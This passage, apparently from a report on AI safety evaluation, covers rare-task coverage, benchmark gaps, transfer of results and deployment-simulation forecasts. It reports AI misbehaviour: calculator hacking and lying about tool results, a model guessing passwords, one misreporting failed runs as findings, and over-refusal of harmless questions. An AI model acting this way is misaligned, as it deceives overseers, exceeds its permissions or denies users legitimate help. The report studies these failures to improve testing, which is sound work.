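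Calculations based on a sample of usage are also valid only if usage stays the same. If the developer releases a tool in June that connects the model to laboratory robots, a sample from May contains none of the resulting sessions and can't be used to count them. New users can also change usage. If a hospital chain signs up, its staff may bring hundreds of tasks that existing customers never had. The evaluator should take a new sample after any such change.

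Testers can also check the estimate against a second sample. If nothing has changed, about 600 of the next 100,000 sessions should belong to categories absent from the first sample. If 1,500 do, the traffic or the labelling has changed, and the old estimate no longer applies.

Labelling errors can push the estimate in either direction. If the labelling model invents a unique category for one session in 1,000, it adds 100 false categories to $n_1$ and raises the estimate from 0.6% to 0.7%. A model that must choose from a fixed list gives new tasks old names, which makes the missing mass look close to zero. Outsiders can't calculate the missing mass from published usage data, because privacy limits remove every category that appears only once, but a developer could safely publish the two numbers in the formula.

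Because the estimate depends only on these 600 categories, the evaluator can have a second model check all of them. If 150 are odd wordings of tasks already on the list, the estimate falls to 0.45%. This check is likely to matter more than a better formula. Lee and Böhme wrote a program that searches for improved estimators, and the ones it found had about 80% of the original's mean squared error, which makes the typical error only about 11% smaller.

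### Why a small missing mass can hold much of the harm

Even a missing mass of 0.6% is six times the size of the worked deployment's entire high-stakes stratum, which accounts for about 95% of expected harm. Under the formula, a large part of that stratum could be in the missing mass.

Suppose the stratum consists of 100 tasks, each as rare as the chemist's. A sample of 100,000 sessions will miss about 37 of them. Those 37 tasks account for only 3,700 of the 60,000 unseen sessions a month, but if the model fails on them at the stratum's average rate of one in 100, they produce 37 serious failures a month. With a weight of 1,000 each, these failures make up about 35% of the deployment's expected harm.

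Software testers can draw a stronger conclusion from the same formula. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no test has exposed an error so far, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next automatically generated input will expose one. This works because an input that exposes an error would count as something new. In usage data, however, the categories are tasks, and a model can fail at a familiar task as well as at a new one. The 0.6% therefore only estimates how often unseen tasks come up, and doesn't limit the chance of failure or the harm.

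Outside lists reduce this problem because they can include tasks that the sample missed. The evaluator can measure how much they help by checking how many of the roughly 600 sessions from unseen categories in the second sample involve tasks on the outside lists. If 450 do, about 0.15% of traffic, or 15,000 sessions a month, still involves tasks on neither list.

### Matching existing tests to the list

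The evaluator then records which tasks each available test covers. A language model can do most of this. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, gave GPT-5 each benchmark task and a list of work domains and skills, and asked it to pick all that applied. When they checked 90 tasks by hand, agreement was 91% for domains and 89% for skills.

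An error rate of about one in ten is acceptable for measuring broad patterns, but it is risky for rare tasks, because one mislabelled test is enough to make an untested category appear covered. People should therefore check every match for high-stakes tasks and for any other category with only a few tests.

A test can cover a task's subject without testing the task itself. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with the questions people ask and found that the benchmarks concentrate on scientific facts, whereas users want broader, more practical knowledge. Similarly, a question about why a compound reacts with air tests knowledge relevant to the chemist's task, but a model could answer it perfectly and still recommend the wrong equipment for moving the compound.

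It helps to match tests to specific ways of causing harm before matching them to tasks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) takes a similar approach with the EU's four systemic risks. It links benchmarks to specific harms, and those harms to the four risks, because the legal categories are broad and most benchmarks measure something narrow. For the chemist's task, the relevant harm might be a fire caused by letting air into a container. A test counts only if a model would fail it for giving advice that leads to that fire.

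By this standard, most tests that seem relevant to the chemist's task don't cover it. Organic chemistry exam questions, chemical-weapons tests and the hazard-listing scenarios in LabSafety Bench all leave it untested. The evaluator should mark the task as untested and note the related results separately, since whether they can fill the gap is a further question. For tasks that do have tests, the list should also include the number of cases, because five cases can't reliably reveal a failure rate of one in 50.

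### Three ways to measure coverage

Once the tests are matched, the evaluator can calculate coverage by category, by sessions and by expected harm. Suppose the worked deployment's list has 2,000 categories: 200 common tasks, 1,700 specialised tasks and the 100 high-stakes rare tasks. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the list is complete and that tasks within a stratum are equally common and fail equally often. Four possible sets of tests then give very different results:

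| Tasks with tests | Coverage of categories | Coverage of sessions | Coverage of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All common tasks | 10% | 95% | 0.1% |
| All common tasks and half of the specialised tasks | 52.5% | 97.5% | 2.4% |
| The 63 high-stakes rare tasks found in the sample | 3.2% | 0.06% | 60% |
| All 100 high-stakes rare tasks | 5% | 0.1% | 95% |

Coverage of categories is the easiest to calculate, but it gives a request for a birthday poem the same weight as the chemist's question. It also changes whenever someone splits or merges a category. Coverage of sessions is much less sensitive to such changes, provided each new category keeps its tests. It gives a fair idea of what most users experience but almost no information about rare tasks. If the list is incomplete, sessions in unlisted tasks should count as untested.

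Coverage of expected harm is the most useful of the three for deciding what to test next, but it is also the least certain, because it depends on failure rates that nobody knows before testing. An evaluator can start by assuming that the model fails equally often on every task, multiply each stratum's sessions by its harm weight, and update the estimate as results arrive. In the worked deployment, the starting estimate gives the high-stakes stratum about 41% of the expected harm instead of 95%. This is far too low, but still high enough to show that a stratum with one session in a thousand needs attention.

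Yu and colleagues similarly recommend adjusting benchmark scores by combining them with estimates of how often each situation occurs in real use. In their example, systems with similar scores differed by a factor of about ten in implied risk after release.

### How much real work the benchmarks cover

In the broadest recent comparison of benchmarks with real work, Wang and colleagues examined 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills. Coverage of skills was higher because a single task can involve several, such as finding information and analysing data.

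Even 56.5% overstates how much the benchmarks cover, because one matching task is enough for a whole job family to count as covered. Wang and colleagues appear to have counted O\*NET's 23 broad job families, of which the benchmarks reached 13, since every domain figure in the study's table is a multiple of one twenty-third. Their list also includes 5,806 narrower tasks in occupations that involve computers, and coverage at that level is probably much lower.

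Most of the tests concern computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital but makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but makes up 0.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to benchmark designers' preference for tasks that are easy to specify and check. That preference is a poor basis for choosing safety tests, because serious failures are more likely to go unnoticed in work that is hard to check.

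To save money, Wang and colleagues matched only 10,288 of the tasks. They drew small batches from each benchmark until new batches added little coverage. This is sensible for measuring broad domains, but it could easily miss the only test in a large benchmark that deals with reactive chemicals, so someone looking for tests of rare tasks has to search the whole benchmark.

GDPval was the broadest benchmark in the study, covering 11 of the 23 job families. Its full version has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose the five mainly digital occupations in each that earn the most in total. This selects for economic importance, so a dangerous task in a small occupation is unlikely to be included. They also left out physical work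 and tasks that require proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge, which excludes much of what specialists do.

GDPval provides rare evidence about severity. Experts reviewed the cases in which GPT-5, now several generations old, had lost to a human professional, and rated about 3% of them catastrophic. That rating covers failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical injury. The 3% is a share of the model's losses, so the rate across all tasks was lower. The public set has only 220 tasks, too few to show which occupations are most dangerous.

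Newer benchmarks cover some of the missing occupations. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacked, including bioinformatics and environmental science. This brings the combined total to 80 occupations, though the new ones have only about two tasks each. *OccuBench* (2026) covers 100 professional scenarios in 65 specialised fields, and reports that most of them, including nuclear safety and drug screening, had no existing benchmark that could test them.

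OccuBench has 382 test cases, about four per scenario, so it can show that a model struggles with a kind of work but can't measure uncommon failures. It also excludes cases that were never solved. This removes broken tests and makes models easier to compare, but it may also remove tasks that models always get wrong. A safety evaluator would want to look at the unsolved cases before discarding them.

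Gaps remain even in software, the field with the most tests. *TerminalWorld* (2026) sorted 1,530 command-line tasks into 18 categories. Terminal-Bench, an established benchmark for such work, had very few tests of some everyday tasks, like managing cloud infrastructure. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a common task has tests just because its field does.

### What the safety benchmarks cover

Studies of safety benchmarks usually compare them with lists of risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies named in the EU's Code of Practice. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its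 own.

The study suggests that the number of questions is a poor measure of coverage, since nearly 200,000 of them left several listed risks untested. It doesn't show that developers ignore such dangers, because four of the six benchmarks mainly test knowledge or reasoning, and developers run separate tests for dangerous capabilities.

The survey by Rauh and colleagues, which covers evaluations published up to December 2023, found the same problem in earlier tests. It found only four evaluations of audio output and none of video, although models could already produce convincing speech and music. Popular subjects also had gaps, which a table with "bias" marked as covered would have hidden. Of 95 evaluations of toxic or unfair portrayals of people, 23% measured bias through links between gender and occupation, and few covered traits such as age or disability.

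Test designers could make gaps in their tests easier to find by stating what they left out. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks did so. For the rest, an evaluator has to read the test cases to find out what is missing.

None of these studies matches safety tests to ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues compared skill tests with occupations, while Prandi and colleagues compared test questions with a list of risks. The chemist's task could appear covered in both, under science in one and chemical risks in the other, even if no one had checked whether a model's advice on moving a reactive liquid would start a fire.

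## Whether results on tested tasks carry over to untested ones

The example deployment has 2,000 task categories, and few evaluators could test them all. For most rare tasks, the evaluator has to infer how the model will do from tests of similar work. In the chemist's case, the evaluator has to decide whether high marks in organic chemistry are evidence that the model will give safe advice on moving a liquid that ignites in air. Recent studies suggest that such inferences are fairly reliable for predicting whether a model can do a task, but much less so for how often it will cause serious harm.

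### Why results might carry over

Different tasks often need the same skills. Advising the chemist requires knowledge of what the liquid reacts with, spatial reasoning about the equipment, and the ability to keep the steps in order. Each of these skills is also part of many tasks that already have tests. But the evaluator needs a complete list of the skills a task requires, because strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another.

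Training is also so broad that few requests are entirely new to a model, but this helps only if the training data contain enough about the task. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on facts that seldom appear in training data. It explains that a fact's expected influence on the model is proportional to how often it appears, and that updates from more common material can overwrite what the model learned from a rare example. It also cites evidence that larger models lose less rare knowledge, so results from small or old models probably overstate the problem in today's models.

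A model may also have general dispositions, such as caution. A model trained to be careful about drug doses may be careful about reactive chemicals too. Its caution will carry over only if it recognises the danger in the new setting and has learned to respond to danger itself instead of to particular words. A model that warns only when it reads "toxic" or "explosive" would not warn a chemist who mentions only the name of a compound.

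Shared skills and broad training mostly affect a model's ability, while its dispositions affect whether it behaves safely, so a capable model can still behave unsafely. For example, it might describe the correct transfer technique without asking whether the chemist has a supply of inert gas, or without saying when to stop. Greater ability can also increase the danger, because a user will probably look elsewhere after receiving nonsense but may follow all ten steps of a procedure that contains one error. Evaluators should therefore predict ability and safe behaviour separately, and not use a test of one as evidence about the other without checking.

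### Predicting ability from what a task demands

ADeLe is the most developed method for predicting results on new tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried it on 15 language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The method rates each test question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and how unusual the question is. A rating of 0 means the question makes no such demand, and the top rating is "5 or above". A language model does the rating from written instructions, so evaluators can rate a new task before anyone has graded an answer to it.

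The model being tested gets a profile on the same scales. Its ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The method predicts failure because the task demands a 4 on the second scale, where the model has only a 2. The model's 4 on the third scale doesn't make up for this, because the task demands only a 1 there.

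Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict the chance of success from the ratings. They had 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To see how well the predictions carried over, they held back random questions, then whole tasks and finally whole benchmarks.

| What the predictor had not seen | Chance of ranking a success above a failure | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
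|---|---|---|
| Random questions from familiar tasks | 84% | 1 point |
| Whole tasks | 81% | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks | 75% | 4 points |

The middle column shows how often the method predicts a higher chance of success for a question the model answered correctly than for one the model got wrong. Guessing would score 50%, as would predicting the model's average score for every question. The method also beat a language model trained to predict success from the question's text, which scored 79% on unseen tasks.

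This is good evidence that ability carries over in a predictable way. Predictions get worse as the untested tasks get further from the tested ones, since the drop from whole tasks to whole benchmarks is twice the drop from random questions to whole tasks. For models that reason at length before answering, the kind now in wide use, the score fell by 5 to 11 points on unseen benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is that 63 tasks don't cover enough combinations of demands, which more varied tests could fix.

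Most of the benchmarks require no spatial reasoning, so they provide little basis for predicting how well a model will advise the chemist on handling equipment. The predictions are also too imprecise. The chemist's model fails seriously 2% of the time, and the average gap of four points is twice the rate the evaluator wants to know. The method can help the evaluator decide whether a model is likely to be competent at the task, but it can't distinguish a serious failure rate of 2% from one of 0.2%. The 18 scales measure the ability and knowledge that questions demand of a model, though Zhou and colleagues say that others could add scales for traits that affect safety.

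### From computer work to robots

General models' recent progress with robots is an example of ability carrying over. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with demonstrations of 3D modelling, people wondered whether its spatial reasoning would help it control machines. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge, with very good results after five attempts. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the same model guided a humanoid robot through cleaning up a kitchen it had never seen, by choosing from a library of ready-made movements. No one had trained the system on data from that kitchen.

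These are demonstrations, which people usually publish only when they work. A better test is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which gave models control of a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could carry forward only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts at the task in scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2.

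Success rates varied widely around the average from task to task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts, all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack.

Suppose an evaluator had tested GPT-6.2 Astra on every task except laundry and used its average success rate to predict the laundry result. The model succeeded in 61 of those 90 attempts, so the prediction would have been 68%, but the actual result was zero. For the toy piano, the same method gives a prediction of 57%, but the actual result was 100%. A person who thought about the physical skills involved would have predicted both results better, since cloth is soft and changes shape while piano keys stay where they are. This supports the idea behind ADeLe that predictions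 should start from what a task demands.

The model also had five practice attempts, so 61% is probably higher than it would achieve without them. A chemist who asks a rare question usually gets the model's first attempt. Artificial Analysis also gives partial credit in its main score, where GPT-6.2 Astra has 71.0 out of 100. Partial credit makes sense for measuring progress, but a safety evaluator shouldn't use it, because a robot that stops halfway through pouring hot water may do more harm than one that never picks up the kettle.

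Results also depend on how the model is connected to the machine. In its robotics tests, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose. Testing a model with one set of tools therefore gives only weak evidence about the same model with another. In the worked example's deployment, there are two separate task categories if some users ask about moving reactive chemicals and others have an agent move them with a laboratory robot.

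### Rare diseases and local law

Success at diagnosing common diseases may not carry over to rare ones, even though medicine and law are the fields where people most often assume that a high exam score will. In MIMIC-RD, a study described by Badhe and colleagues, open-source models that do well on common conditions failed to predict about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even when the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms. Both tasks require the same skill of reasoning from symptoms to a diagnosis, so the most likely explanation is that the models know too little about the rare diseases to apply it.

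The 60% figure comes from open-source models, which trail the best ones, and rare diseases are hard for doctors too. Missing a diagnosis also isn't always a serious failure in this report's sense. It does little harm if the model's answer expresses uncertainty and recommends a specialist, but a confident diagnosis of a common illness may delay treatment for months.

In law, too, models can do well on standardised bar exams and still invent answers about local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and rarely cited cases. A tenant who asks how many days they have to contest an eviction in a particular county needs a local fact that general legal reasoning can't supply. The model may also state a wrong deadline as fluently as the right one, so the tenant has no warning that it is wrong.

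In both fields, an evaluator can ask whether someone could work out the answer to an untested task from general principles. If so, tests of related tasks are reasonable evidence of how a model will do on the untested one. If the answer depends on a fact that appears in few documents, tests of general skill are weak evidence, unless the model can look the fact up and the tests include that step. The chemist's task requires both kinds of knowledge, because general chemistry explains why air must stay out, but a model must have learned the correct needle and pressure or be able to look them up.

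### Accuracy and dangerous errors in radiology

The most detailed evidence on whether accuracy predicts safety comes from *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. Beforehand, a radiologist labelled a wrong option high-risk if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. The researchers counted an error as dangerously overconfident if the model kept choosing a high-risk option when asked the same question repeatedly.

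Every model answered every question under six conditions. In one, it saw only the question. In others, it also received evidence a clinician had written to support the right answer, the same evidence with one distracting sentence, or material retrieved from a radiology website. The last column below is calculated from the first two.

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | Share of wrong answers that were high-risk |
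|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Clinician's evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| Clinician's evidence with a distraction | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| Search in several steps | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |

The paper's title is slightly stronger than these averages support. In all five conditions, between 40% and 47% of the wrong answers were high-risk, so an evaluator could have roughly estimated the rate of high-risk errors from accuracy alone. That estimate would have failed when comparing conditions with similar accuracy. Searching in several steps was more accurate than a single search, but it produced more high-risk errors and raised dangerous overconfidence from 5.7% to 8.0%, so someone choosing between the two systems on accuracy would have picked the more dangerous one. Adding one distracting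 sentence lowered accuracy by less than two points but increased high-risk errors by about a third.

The high-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. When models saw only the question, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models (53% to 97%) made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. Those 15 questions make up 7.5% of the test but account for at least a third of the high-risk errors in that condition. An evaluator who tested 20 of the 200 questions at random would have a 19% chance of missing all 15, and in that case would think the models considerably safer than they are.

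Because so many models fail on the same questions, testing a second model adds less reassurance than it seems to. If five models agree on how to move a reactive liquid, they may all have learned the same mistake. Getting the same answer from one model repeatedly is also a poor sign of safety. On a scale where 100 means a model always chose the same option, consistency averaged 94.9 for correct answers and 87.8 for high-risk errors.

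Differences between conditions explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while differences between model families explained 8%. The first figure is partly a result of the study's design, because a clinician who knew the answers wrote the evidence for two of the conditions, and hospitals don't have that kind of help. Wind and colleagues also used only text questions with four or five options, and models that an organisation can run on its own computers, so the exact percentages may not apply to the newest commercial models or to questions that doctors type freely. The study is still a good reason to test a model with the documents and search tools it will have in use.

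### Similar overall scores, different work

Evaluators often rely on a single overall score as evidence of general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one such index. In October 2026 it also tested six leading models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored each model by the share it met of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166, so in this case the index was a good guide to performance on the staff tasks.

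A month later, their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were again roughly tied on the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable scored 17 points higher on Epoch's tasks. Neither model met the standard for an employee. Some of the gap may be luck, since one or two tasks can shift an average over about a dozen by several points. Still, an evaluator who had treated the two models as interchangeable based on the index would have been wrong about this kind of work.

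Another set of tasks produced the opposite ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but judged it weak at software engineering. The ranking of the earlier pair also varied by field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index but scored 164 to Fable's 167 on the software benchmarks. Overall scores depend on which tasks they include, and they include very few rare ones.

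One mistake from Epoch's October test is close to a safety failure. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about those models. It had the technical ability to run the experiment but didn't recognize the missing answers as a sign that something had gone wrong. In a laboratory, the same weakness could lead a model to explain away an unexpected rise in temperature.

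It may also be getting harder to guess where a model is weak. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models still fall well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that these gaps are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors or invented facts. An evaluator's sense of which tasks are similar, if it comes from older models, is therefore a weak basis for predicting results on untested tasks.

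### Whether cautious behaviour carries over

Bad habits learned in training can spread to new situations, as Claude Mythos 5.1's password guessing did, but that doesn't show that caution spreads as readily. Guessing a password can help to finish a task, and stopping usually can't, so training that rewards finished tasks will favour guessing over stopping unless the developer corrects for it.

Studies of different languages provide the clearest evidence that safety training can fail to carry over. Badhe and colleagues summarise work by Shen and colleagues, who found that models were more likely to produce unsafe content and worse at following instructions in languages with little training data. Badhe and colleagues also discuss *The Script-Gap*, which studied Indian languages. People often type these languages in Latin letters, and models did worse on such messages than on messages in the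 languages' own scripts, even when the models appeared to have understood what the user meant.

These results show that an English test isn't enough for a task that people bring in other languages. They can't be used as failure rates for current models, and they concern producing unsafe content, which is a different fault from failing to warn an honest user. An evaluator can cheaply check whether a model's English results carry over to another language by having a specialist who speaks it translate the existing test cases, then comparing how often the model gives the necessary warning in each version.

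Caution can also carry over to tasks that don't need it. Developers adjust models after the main training by rewarding answers that people prefer, and Badhe and colleagues note that the examples used for this are heavily skewed towards common requests. Models may then refuse obscure but harmless questions, or answer them too vaguely to be useful. The chemist might get a refusal because the question resembles one about making a weapon. Counting every refusal as a safe result would make the model look very safe on rare tasks, even if chemists respond by improvising. Graders should record unnecessary refusals separately from safe answers.

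Safe behaviour requires more of an agent than of a chat model. A chat model that warns that a step is dangerous has probably done enough if a chemist will read the warning before acting, but an agent that writes the same warning and then sends the command to the robot has failed. A chat test would give both the same result, so its results carry over to agents only for recognising the danger.

Developers have begun to build tests for restraint in agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, describes it as much better at understanding what users intend and at restraining itself, and mentions a new test modelled on an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Starting from a real incident is sensible because it makes the test realistic, but it also ties the result to one kind of situation, and a developer that knows about an incident will usually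 train against it. The same page reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out how to solve unfamiliar environments. That is strong evidence that the model can cope with new settings, but the trial and error that helps it solve a puzzle would be unsafe when handling a flammable liquid.

### Checking the inference on held-out categories

The evidence supports inferring results on untested tasks from tested ones for some groups of tasks but not others. An evaluator can find out which groups by holding out entire task categories, predicting the model's results on them, and then testing those predictions. Holding out random cases from categories that already have tests would overstate how accurate the predictions are for untested categories, as the ADeLe results show.

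1. Choose the outcome to predict, such as serious failures per 500 cases, and decide how large an error the release decision could tolerate.
2. Draw some categories at random from the untested part of the list. Existing tests aren't a fair sample, because designers prefer work that is easy to check.
3. Predict the result for each category from the tests that already exist, and write the predictions down before running anything new.
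4. Test those categories in the languages and with the tools that users will have.
5. Compare the results with the predictions for each group of similar tasks, paying most attention to categories that failed more often than predicted.
6. Use inference for the remaining categories in a group only if its errors stayed within the limit. Count the others as untested.

A cheaper trial uses only existing results. The evaluator sets aside one category at a time and predicts its failures from the average of the others in its group. The following numbers are invented, and each category has 500 test cases:

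| Group | Held-out category | Predicted serious failures | Observed serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical work | Wiring a pottery kiln | 5.3 | 4 |
| Electrical work | Connecting a home generator | 4.8 | 6 |
| Electrical work | Replacing a fuse box | 5.0 | 5 |
| Electrical work | Repairing a well pump | 5.5 | 3 |
| Electrical work | Wiring a hot tub | 4.5 | 7 |
| Laboratory work | Storing solvents that form peroxides | 6.0 | 1 |
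| Laboratory work | Cleaning up an acid spill | 5.8 | 2 |
| Laboratory work | Heating a sealed vessel | 5.3 | 4 |
| Laboratory work | Drying a solvent | 5.5 | 3 |
| Laboratory work | Destroying leftover sodium | 2.5 | 15 |

Both groups have 25 failures in 2,500 cases, or one in 100, which is also the average for the deployment's high-stakes stratum. In the electrical group, chance could explain every difference between prediction and result. In the laboratory group, the model failed on the sodium task six times as often as predicted, a difference far too large to be chance. The average failure rate for laboratory work is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on any one laboratory task.

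The chemist's task belongs to the laboratory group. An evaluator who applied the group's average to this task would expect one serious failure a month, but the true number is two. For a high-stakes task, that error is large enough to justify testing the task directly.

Moving the sodium task into a new group for reactive materials would make the remaining predictions look much better. The new grouping may well be right, since sodium and the chemist's liquid are dangerous for similar reasons. But the evaluator would have chosen it after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on a fresh set of held-out categories before anyone relies on it.

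Five good predictions aren't enough to trust the electrical group either. If one category in ten were badly wrong, checking five at random would still miss the problem 59% of the time. Getting that below 5% takes 29 checks, or 14,500 graded cases at 500 per check. This is worthwhile for a group with hundreds of categories, but with only 30, the evaluator might as well test them all.

The deployment has 1,700 specialised tasks, enough that inferring some results instead of testing every task would save work, but serious failures on these tasks are rarer, at one in 1,000. A category with 500 cases would have half a failure on average, which is too few to show whether a prediction was right. The evaluator could use 5,000 cases per category, or predict a more common fault, such as leaving out an essential warning. Predicting the common fault needs fewer cases, but the evaluator must first show,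 on tasks with enough failures of both kinds, that the rates of the two rise and fall together.

The check applies only to the model and set of tools tested. The two leading models on Epoch's tasks went from equal scores to a 17-point gap within a month, after both were updated. The evaluator should therefore repeat at least part of the check for every new version.

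## Replaying past conversations through a new model

A developer preparing to release a new model can draw on a large supply of realistic test inputs from the messages people sent to the previous one. In deployment simulation, the developer replays past conversations up to a user's message and lets the new model write the next reply. The replays include whatever rare tasks are in the sample, so nobody has to think of them in advance. OpenAI published the method in June 2026, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how well it worked for models in the GPT-5 series. The method forecasts fairly common misbehaviour reasonably well but is much weaker for rare tasks.

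### How a replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Williams and colleagues used an automated audit for this.
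4. Add any new kinds to the list and freeze the graders, so that the instructions for recognising each kind can't change. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that kind.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Freezing the graders matters because a developer that rewrote their instructions after release couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from the model or the grading. The study used models as graders, and each one judged only the last reply.

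A replay might keep the old model's earlier replies and have the new model write only the next one, so the new model may be continuing from advice it might not have given itself. For example, suppose a chemist asked the old model how to move a liquid that ignites in air, received an answer about inert gas, and then asked which needle to use. The new model would answer only the question about the needle. The replay also stops after that one reply, so it can miss a mistake that develops over several replies. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their estimates when they simulated more turns, but those experiments were preliminary.

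### Coverage as a question of sample size

A written test can include a task only if someone has thought of it. In a random sample of conversations, each task appears about as often as people bring it to the model, so the developer can cover more tasks by replaying more conversations. According to Williams and colleagues, coverage then depends largely on simulating enough conversations and using an audit sensitive enough to detect the failures in them.

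The search for new kinds of misbehaviour used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. A kind that occurs in one reply in 35,000 would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kind, which is good evidence that there was none that occurred in at least one reply in 35,000, provided the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times.

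The evidence for that assumption is a single case. GPT-5.1 had begun to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues later audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have caught this behaviour before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result is only weak evidence that the audit would notice something rarer or harder to recognise.

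### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about what a tool had returned.

Williams and colleagues first tested whether replays could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared the replays with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which were picked from real traffic because they had made earlier models misbehave. Among the comparable cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

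This is a clear advantage, but the comparison is small. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were ties, because neither the old model nor the new one produced any extremist content in that test. When smaller changes are included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16 of 27.

A developer also wants to know how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or 7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies:

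| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times | 3.2 times |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times | 1.2 times |
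| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times | 3.2 times |

On average, the replays predicted rates no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds. They were closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Replays are therefore most useful for the kinds whose rates change a lot, but a developer doesn't know in advance which those will be.

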